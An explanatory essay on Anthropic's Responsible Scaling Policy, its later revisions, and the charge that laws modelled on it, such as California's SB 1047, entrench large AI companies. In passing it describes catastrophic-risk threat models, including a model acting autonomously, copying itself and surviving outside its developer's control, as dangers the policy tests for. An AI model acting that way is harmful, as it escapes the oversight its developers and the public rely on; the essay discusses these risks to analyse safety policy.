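# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the charge that it entrenches large AI companies

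## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the case for basing law on it

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one of a few frontier developers, which train the most capable and expensive general AI systems. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document that sets the safeguards a model needs according to the dangerous capabilities it shows. "Scaling" means making models more capable, largely by training them with more computing power. Anthropic adopted the first version of the policy in September 2023 and had issued eight more by July 2026.

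Almost from the start, Anthropic has also recommended policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy as a model for legislation. Critics say such laws would burden small rivals more than Anthropic and so entrench the largest companies. Judging that charge requires knowing both what the policy requires of Anthropic and what Anthropic wants lawmakers to require of everyone. The two were close to the same in 2023, but they no longer are.

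### What the 2023 policy required

Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of the policy to catastrophic risk, which it defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Examples include thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic excluded misinformation, bias, and slower social damage in which AI plays only an indirect part. It thought a catastrophe could come from people misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons, or from a model acting on its own and spreading in ways nobody intended.

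The policy centres on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens.

| Level | Models at this level | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe: a 2018 language model, a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capability, too unreliable to be of practical use. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, here | Tests for ASL-3 warning signs, security against opportunistic attackers, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
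| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Much stronger security, and expert attempts to break the safeguards before release |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined. An early guess: AI as the main source of a major national security risk, or a model able to copy itself and survive in the real world | Anthropic promised to define the level before training an ASL-3 model |

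The policy has an if-then structure. If a model shows the capabilities of a given level, Anthropic must have that level's safeguards working before it continues. A model that stays below the threshold requires no extra safeguards. ASL-3 had two triggers: a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what a person could do using search engines and textbooks, and a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. A capability counted even if it took further work to bring out, so long as that work cost less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, because Anthropic reasoned that somebody who stole the model could do the same work.

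All this depends on noticing a dangerous capability in time. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. A model that just missed triggering one test would therefore have about two thirds of that compute by the next.

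At ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could deploy a model only if world-class experts, after many dozens of hours on each topic, failed to get seriously useful help from it with, for example, a biological weapon. Automated systems would monitor for misuse, and Anthropic would keep logs for at least 30 days. The expert tests applied to every form of release, and Anthropic said that a model whose weights the developer gives away might be unable to pass them. This matters a good deal to competitors who distribute their models that way.

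The Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. A footnote excluded rival language models from the baseline for measuring risk, because a competitor's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. The board could also amend the policy, including the commitment to pause, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, but it had to do so publicly.

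When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it credited the framework to ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. METR hoped that companies would try out tests and safeguards quickly, and that regulators could later adopt the practices and hire the people who had run them. It also suggested a broader exception than Anthropic's, under which a developer could continue scaling if it thought other companies' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted every other remedy, and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

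### From company policy to law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want Anthropic's own text written into law, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He said companies would improve on one another's policies, and governments would turn the best elements into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight. He argued that regular testing was needed because AI progress is predictable in general but not in its particulars, and compared it to a car industry in which any new model might suddenly gain a dangerous power.

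The warning against copying was sound. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic 2026, version history). Version 2.0, issued that month, dropped the margin as a fixed requirement and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. If a legislature had enacted the 2023 numbers, it would have been enforcing figures that Anthropic gave up within thirteen months.

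Later the same month, Anthropic made its fullest argument for legislation in *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months and cited the speed of AI progress. In a year, the share of real-world programming problems that the best models could solve on one benchmark had risen from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent. The paper named three elements of good regulation.

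Anthropic first argued for transparency, saying the law should require companies to publish RSP-like policies and risk evaluations of each new generation of models, with some way to check that the statements are true. Because a company could be transparent about a weak policy, Anthropic said the law should also create incentives for safeguards that work. Regulators might list the threats a policy must address and leave the details to companies, or they might set the standards themselves. Anthropic also wanted the rules to be simple and narrowly aimed, partly because it believed burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the cause of preventing catastrophe.

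Of these, the incentives would do most to change what companies do, but Anthropic was least definite about them and admitted that it was uncertain about the exact mechanism. By then it had been through the fight over California's SB 1047, a bill it judged positive overall but imperfect. It was more confident about costs, saying companies could follow RSPs "while remaining competitive in the marketplace". That is good evidence that Anthropic can do so, but much weaker evidence that a firm with a tenth of the staff could.

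Anthropic argued that voluntary policies are not enough because outsiders cannot verify that a company keeps to its policy, and nothing prevents a company from setting itself a very low bar. In his October 2023 essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano added that some developers would probably never adopt such a policy, and that the public should demand more safety than developers are likely to volunteer. METR likewise expected outsiders to seek higher standards than companies had imposed on themselves. On this reasoning, the law should be at least as strict as company policies.

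### Whether company policies forestall stronger law

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe thought the effect would be the opposite. They feared that a government that sees a serious-looking industry plan may feel less need to act, or may adopt that plan as the most it will ever require. In that autumn's debate on online forums, simeon_c (2023) argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that RSPs lack core components of ordinary risk management and let companies oversell while underdelivering. He expected the framework to do harm by default. A commenter on Christiano's essay went further, arguing that if Anthropic lobbied governments to enforce its own home-made framework, it would create a perception of safety without the substance. This would support regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense.

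This complaint, that the law would be too weak to restrain Anthropic, is easy to confuse with the entrenchment charge, which is that the law would be burdensome enough to crush Anthropic's smaller rivals. The two are in tension. Both could be true of the same law only if it required a lot of paperwork but did little for safety, which is possible.

Christiano replied that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, but that he expected them to make it easier. A concrete published policy gives outsiders something to criticise, informs regulators about what is practicable, and makes serious precautions look normal. He added that he was no expert on policy, and that where he had argued for RSPs, the likely alternative was less action. Other participants disputed the assumption that there is one narrow window for legislation and that a mediocre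 law would waste it. They argued that governments stay free to go further, and that it is easier to give new tasks to an existing regulator than to create one. In response to this worry, METR edited its page a month after publication to say that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation "now or in the future".

The record since then favours the reply, but not by much. Anthropic (2026) noted in February that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Voluntary policies plainly did not prevent legislation. But those governments chiefly took transparency from the prototype, which was its least demanding element. Anthropic also conceded that safety had yet to make meaningful progress at the US federal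 level, and blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. It is hard to tell whether company policies also took some pressure off Congress, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### What version 3 changed

The pause pledge survived the early revisions. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month, the company activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, and it later judged their cost reasonable.

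Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, confirms this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

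Anthropic explained that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials that might have settled the question took so long that stronger models were released before they finished. Such unclear evidence persuades few governments. The safeguards for higher levels also looked unattainable for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had described the top level of its security scale as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but said it preferred to restructure the policy openly.

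Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, lists what the company plans to do regardless of others alongside what it recommends for the whole industry, and says about the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations can be much stricter than the plans. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and policy advice to governments on the most likely threats. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not reliably defeat the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which would probably require security near the second-highest level on RAND's scale.

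"Dropped" needs some qualification, because Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026, and an appendix keeps two conditional promises to delay. Both concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, it will delay when it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If it needs to catch up, it will delay when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk contained. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with secretive rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do.

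The 2023 policy did not let Anthropic use competitors' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Version 3 lets the company justify going ahead partly on the grounds that others already impose the risk. It must publish its reasoning, and both the board and the Trust must approve if that argument plays a major role.

### Asking more of law than of itself

Four months after giving up the unilateral pause, Anthropic called for binding regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the nature of the risks had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed rules, so the company had settled on transparency. He said the dangers were now clear, and he wanted something like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse releases.

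In the accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers regularly engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk assessments. Its own policy guarantees an outside review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough. One option in the framework would let a government agency prohibit a developer from deploying further models, directly or by going to court.

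This position is coherent, because a company may sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone, as a fishing fleet may want a quota. Anthropic presents its problem as one of collective action. The change also weakens a simple form of the entrenchment charge. If a legislature had enacted the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have spent little to comply because it already followed those rules, while its rivals would have had to spend money to catch up. The 2026 proposals would impose new costs on Anthropic as well.

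But the case for legislation has lost some of its original support. A prototype is persuasive because it has been tried, and Anthropic has tried its policy only up to ASL-3. For anything stricter, lawmakers have only the company's reasoning to rely on. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected them to bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

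## The charge that such laws protect incumbents

The accusations that Axios expected came within two months, though Anthropic had faced them before. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

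Sacks had left that post by August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this nonsense. The quotation is hearsay, and even if accurate, it would show what Amodei expected, not that he meant to use the law to bring it about. Sacks repeated his accusation against Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the accusation as being that Anthropic plays on fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so gets rid of competing start-ups and open-source models. Sacks added that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers, and that models would wait for approval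 while China went ahead without such constraints.

Similar suspicions appear elsewhere in the press. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, said more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* said Amodei wants what every chief executive wants, "to write his own rules".

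Noah objects to the companies writing the rules, while Sacks objects to the burden those rules place on everyone else. Noah's warning would still apply to a law that placed no burden on small rivals.

### Capture, rivals' costs and bootleggers

The term "regulatory capture" covers at least three separate ideas in economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Control over who may enter the market is one of the things they most want from the state. For instance, an occupation that persuades a legislature to require a licence keeps newcomers out and can charge more, which harms both customers and would-be entrants.

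*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes how a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs more than its own. Suppose a rule adds $1 to one firm's cost of producing each unit and $3 to everybody else's. If the market price then rises by $3, the first firm earns $2 more on each unit. This happens even if the regulator is honest and enforces the rule evenly.

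A fixed annual cost stays the same however much a firm sells, so it gives the firm little reason to raise its prices. But it may lead a small firm to leave the market or never enter it. The entrenchment charge is mostly about fixed costs, so it depends on whether those costs are large enough to keep any firm out.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is about how such rules win political support. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public. The bootleggers' gain doesn't show that the Baptists were insincere or that the law was bad. Yandle described two groups, whereas Anthropic's critics say one company fills both roles. This is also possible, since a company can sincerely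 fear a catastrophe and also notice that the remedy would hurt its competitors.

### Effect and motive

The word "strategy" in Sacks's post joins a claim about what a law does to a claim about why its sponsor wants it. These can come apart. A law might shut out small firms although its sponsors only wanted to prevent a disaster, and a greedy sponsor might back a law that harms nobody. Written out in full, the charge has five premises:

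1. Duties like those in the Responsible Scaling Policy carry large fixed costs.
2. Anthropic already bears those costs.
3. A law would extend them to Anthropic's rivals.
4. They weigh more heavily on smaller firms.
5. Anthropic seeks the law for that reason.

Somebody who can establish only the first four has a good argument for amending the law, but has not shown that Anthropic schemed. Neither the effect nor the scheme amounts to capture unless the public ends up worse off. Kahn makes this point with restaurants. He writes that big chains probably find it easier to comply with the rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with food safety laws than without them. Some readers may object that the comparison is limited because opening a restaurant is cheap. Losing two competitors also matters much more in a market of half a dozen companies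 than in one of 3,000.

### What compliance costs

Amodei himself supplied some evidence of a fixed cost. He told the Bletchley summit that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the Responsible Scaling Policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. Together, they spent the equivalent of eight or nine weeks of one senior person's full-time work. Several teams, including security and red teaming (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses), also had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 on time.

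None of this work depends on how many customers a company has, but Anthropic had to do some of it because it went first. A developer writing a policy now can borrow from Anthropic's published text, which saves a lot of drafting but doesn't reduce the cost of security staff.

Estimates of the work required by actual laws are rough. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, asked leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, and estimate the work of complying with it. AEI's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic* reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. The estimate predates New York's March 2026 amendment of the act.

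An earlier AEI article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), examined a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade associations called the total far too low, and three chatbots gave first-year figures between 280 and 1,140 hours per company. Rinehart reasonably calls all such estimates "heroic". When Congress's auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork in 2018, they found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

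Rinehart's article also gives hourly rates, so the hours can be roughly converted into dollars. If lawyers did all 2,810 hours at $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists assumed for a set of privacy rules, the RAISE Act would cost a developer about $283,000 in its first year. At $395, a market rate for contract software engineers, the same hours would cost $1.1 million. During the debate on SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, experts estimated that a training run large enough to fall under that law would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. Even the higher compliance figure is less than 2 per cent of that.

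The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) found a similar proportion for Europe, calculating that the heaviest set of duties then under discussion would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model. The Future Society used its result to argue for stricter rules, while AEI used its own to warn lawmakers against dismissing the costs. Their agreement on modest sums, despite opposite aims, is somewhat reassuring.

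However, none of these numbers comes from a company's accounts, and the American ones count hours of compliance work. They leave out the cost of safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a criminal group from stealing a model's weights. So the premise of large fixed costs looks weak for laws that mainly require disclosure. It is plausible for a law that required ASL-3 protections or better, but these estimates cannot show how much those protections would cost.

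### Who already pays, and who would have to start

Anthropic has more or less granted that it already does what the disclosure laws require and that the laws extend the same duties to others. When it endorsed SB 53, it pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to its system cards, the reports it publishes on what each model can and cannot do, and said that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing.

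Anthropic was not the only company to do this, which is a problem for the critics. The same endorsement says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and gives those three, Meta and Anthropic as examples. A head start that Anthropic shares with its biggest competitors is of little use against them. If these laws protect anyone, they protect the group, which is closer to Stigler's theory of an industry keeping out new entrants than to Salop and Scheffman's theory of a single firm raising its rivals' costs.

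The laws also do not reach most start-ups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's amended act applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and offer it in the state. The act does not cover a company that only uses or hosts somebody else's model, or builds a product on top of it. The new costs fall on firms that train frontier models and had no such policy before.

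Sacks's argument about China is also hard to reconcile with his argument about capture. If Chinese developers will not face the same constraints, an American law raises Anthropic's costs but spares some of its competitors, which makes it a poor way for Anthropic to burden its rivals. He could answer that New York's act covers anyone who offers a frontier model there, including Chinese developers. But then the disadvantage he fears for American companies depends on how well the state can enforce its law abroad.

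However, the stricter rules that Anthropic has proposed since version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy would be harder for a small company to afford than for Anthropic, though they would cost Anthropic money too.

### The weight on smaller firms

An invented example shows why size matters. Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
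|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $400 million | 1.25% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest firm pays a thousand times as much as the largest. The cost could put the smallest firm out of business, while the largest would hardly notice it. The same ratio holds for any cost that does not grow with the business.

The result depends heavily on the $5 million figure. If the real figure were the $283,000 calculated above, the smallest firm would pay 1.4 per cent of its revenue, which is a burden but survivable. The example also assumes that the law imposes the same duties on every developer, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than about $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers would still have some duties in New York, where Davis Wright Tremaine notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report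 when it releases a model. That requirement would apply to the $400 million firm in the table.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure here. A company with sales of $20 million cannot pay for a frontier training run from those sales, so it would have to use investors' money. It is more useful to compare that company's compliance costs with the cost of the model. Firms with little revenue and little capital are the most exposed, and very few of them are training at the frontier.

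### Whether Anthropic wants the law for that reason

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its share offering. In it, the company warns investors that its positions on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026) also highlights this warning in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes further passages in which Anthropic says it has advocated rules that "could increase our compliance burdens" or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic adds that regulators could use its disclosures to demand more of it than of less open companies.

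These statements appear to contradict what Sacks alleges, because a company that expected regulation to cripple its rivals would present it to investors as an advantage, and Anthropic tells them it could hurt the company. But the statements come from a list of risks, where companies set out what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company would not disclose a plan to exclude competitors there. The filing shows that Anthropic sees how regulation could hurt it, but not whether it expects regulation to hurt others more.

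Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but wants other limits on the pace of AI to apply across the industry. A company that fears a dangerous race would want everyone to slow down together, but so would a company that wants to keep its lead.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First, an advocacy group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The gift shows that Anthropic cares about the outcome, but either concern for safety or commercial interest could explain it. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political committee with billionaire backers, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. If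 such spending proved a commercial motive, it would prove one for those donors too.

People who have watched the company closely tend to think its leaders believe what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression, but the commentator Liron Shapira, a harsh critic cited in the article, agreed that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried. Shapira objected that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it continues to build AI. The leaders' sincerity does not refute the fifth premise, because people can honestly hold a belief and still find it easier to hold when it benefits them.

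Better evidence of a company's motives would come from a bill where each possible motive would lead it to seek different amendments. A company trying to burden its rivals would want expensive duties and a low coverage threshold. One that simply disliked being regulated would ask for lighter duties for everyone, and one that mainly feared catastrophe would defend the safeguards that cost it most.

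## What Anthropic asked for on SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have made something close to the Responsible Scaling Policy compulsory for the most expensive AI models. Anthropic wrote to the state about the bill twice, first to list the changes it wanted and then to give its view of the amended version.

### The bill before Anthropic's first letter

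The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that many operations.

The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), its name for a plan like Anthropic's. The SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited outside auditors and, from 2027, adjusted the computing threshold. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the computing cost of training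 for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones, even if no harm had occurred. A company that spent $100 million on computing to train a model would therefore have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for an inadequate plan.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, and so did some start-ups. Elon Musk joined them in late August, though he called the decision a "tough call" (Fortune, 2024). Meta, OpenAI and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared for smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants".

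The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the Assembly committee in June that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers because it regulated models built on existing ones less strictly than models trained from scratch. A newcomer would therefore find it easier to adapt an incumbent's model than to build a competing one. That is a fair point about incentives, but the newcomer would face the heavier duties only if it spent more than $100 million on a single training run.

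### The July letter

On 23 July 2024 Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic said it might or might not support the bill.

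Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". It wanted large developers to have a safety and security protocol (SSP), describe it truthfully to the public, and have a reason to make it work. Under its proposal, the state would require an SSP but leave the contents to the company. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could act only if the company had failed to write, publish or follow an SSP, if it had made materially false statements about the SSP, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

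Beyond that, the law would work through liability. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the company's plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor plan contributed to the disaster could share liability even if somebody else misused its model. Dempsey compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

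Anthropic saw no need for the Frontier Model Division because so little would be left to enforce in advance. It warned that an office with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models might harm start-ups and independent developers too. It also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, because it thought the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

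### Who stood to gain

Most of these requests would have eased the burden on every company the bill covered, including Anthropic's competitors. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have little reason to make such requests, unless it expected the bill's duties to burden it more than they burdened its rivals.

Some of Anthropic's requests would have helped smaller firms in particular. Anthropic asked that a state agency be able to raise the coverage threshold, and did not ask that it be able to lower it. A higher threshold would first have exempted the developers whose covered models were cheapest to train.

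Anthropic also proposed a new threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Under the committee's June text, a company that used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one, with all of a developer's duties. Anthropic suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The percentage would set the threshold for any model that cost more than $100 million, so another firm could spend up to $100 million adapting a $1 billion model before the duties applied. Anthropic said this would limit the requirements to larger, better-resourced companies.

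That request can also be read less generously. The committee had pointed out that the original developer stayed responsible for the safety of models fine-tuned below the threshold. A higher threshold would make original developers responsible for more fine-tuned models, which would matter most to companies like Meta that let anyone download and modify their models. Anthropic does not release its models that way. Still, the firms doing the fine-tuning would clearly have benefited.

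Of Anthropic's requests, the one most likely to hurt small firms was to remove Section 22605, which covered pricing. In the version the California Legislature printed on 5 June, the section would have required companies selling access to a covered model or a large computing cluster to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule, and barred "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices. A start-up could have used those rules to challenge a cloud company that secretly gave a bigger customer better terms. Anthropic said the section had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. The company had an interest in the outcome because it sold model access and bought a lot of computing power.

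The protection was weaker than it sounds, though. Prices had to be uniform only "at a given level of quality and quantity", which seems to allow discounts for bulk buyers. Cluster operators could offer free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers, but the section made no such exception for commercial start-ups, which might therefore have lost special offers. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, says that start-ups as well as larger companies had warned of unintended consequences.

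Anthropic's liability proposal could also have favoured established companies. Courts would have judged a developer's plan against "best practices or relevant standards", which in a young field would come largely from the companies that wrote the first plans. A newcomer that had done things differently might have struggled to defend itself, even if it had good reasons.

Anthropic did not invent this comparison. Under the 5 June text, the Frontier Model Division already had to propose jury instructions that compared a developer's plan with those of "comparable developers". The final bill put the comparison into the statute and changed the wording to developers of "comparably powerful models". That might have been harder on a small company, because a court would compare its plan with Anthropic's or OpenAI's even if they had many times its staff. But the comparison was only one of four factors,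 none of them conclusive.

### What the legislature accepted

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request | Main beneficiaries | In the final bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the Frontier Model Division | All covered developers | Yes, but the existing Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
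| Limit enforcement before harm | All covered developers | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Let companies decide what an SSP contains | All covered developers | Partly: a list of required contents remained |
| Allow the coverage threshold to rise | Developers just above it | Partly: the agency could move the computing threshold either way, but not the $100 million minimum |
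| Set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent | Smaller firms adapting models | Mostly: a flat $10 million minimum, alongside the threshold in operations |
| Remove the uniform-pricing rule | Large buyers and sellers, perhaps some start-ups | Yes |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Cloud companies and their customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | All covered developers | No, still 72 hours |

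The concession on enforcement was smaller than some press reports made it sound. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The amendments removed the threat of a penalty when there was neither harm nor imminent danger, but the final text still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction to enforce that. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

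The final bill was stricter than the June text in one respect. It would require yearly outside audits starting in 2026, whereas the committee had planned to require auditors' certificates only from 2028.

Wiener said he had not given Anthropic everything it wanted, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. But Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities or open-source developers, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wald had a point about whom lawmakers listened to, but the $10 million minimum did help people who adapt open models, and Calvin notes that no agency could have lowered it.

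### The August letter

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Amodei never directly asked Newsom to sign it.

He thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden, and he added that the bill would affect the large frontier developers "while largely exempting smaller players". This would have been a strange reassurance to give the governor if Anthropic had wanted the law to burden smaller players.

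Amodei's main remaining worry was the audits. The Government Operations Agency's guidance on SSPs was not binding, but its rules for auditors were. Auditors had to check compliance with the whole law, including its broad language about reasonable care. He feared that the audits might bring back requirements the legislature had removed, although developers did not have to follow auditors' recommendations. He also called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach". The 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers still bothered him, but he expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers sensibly.

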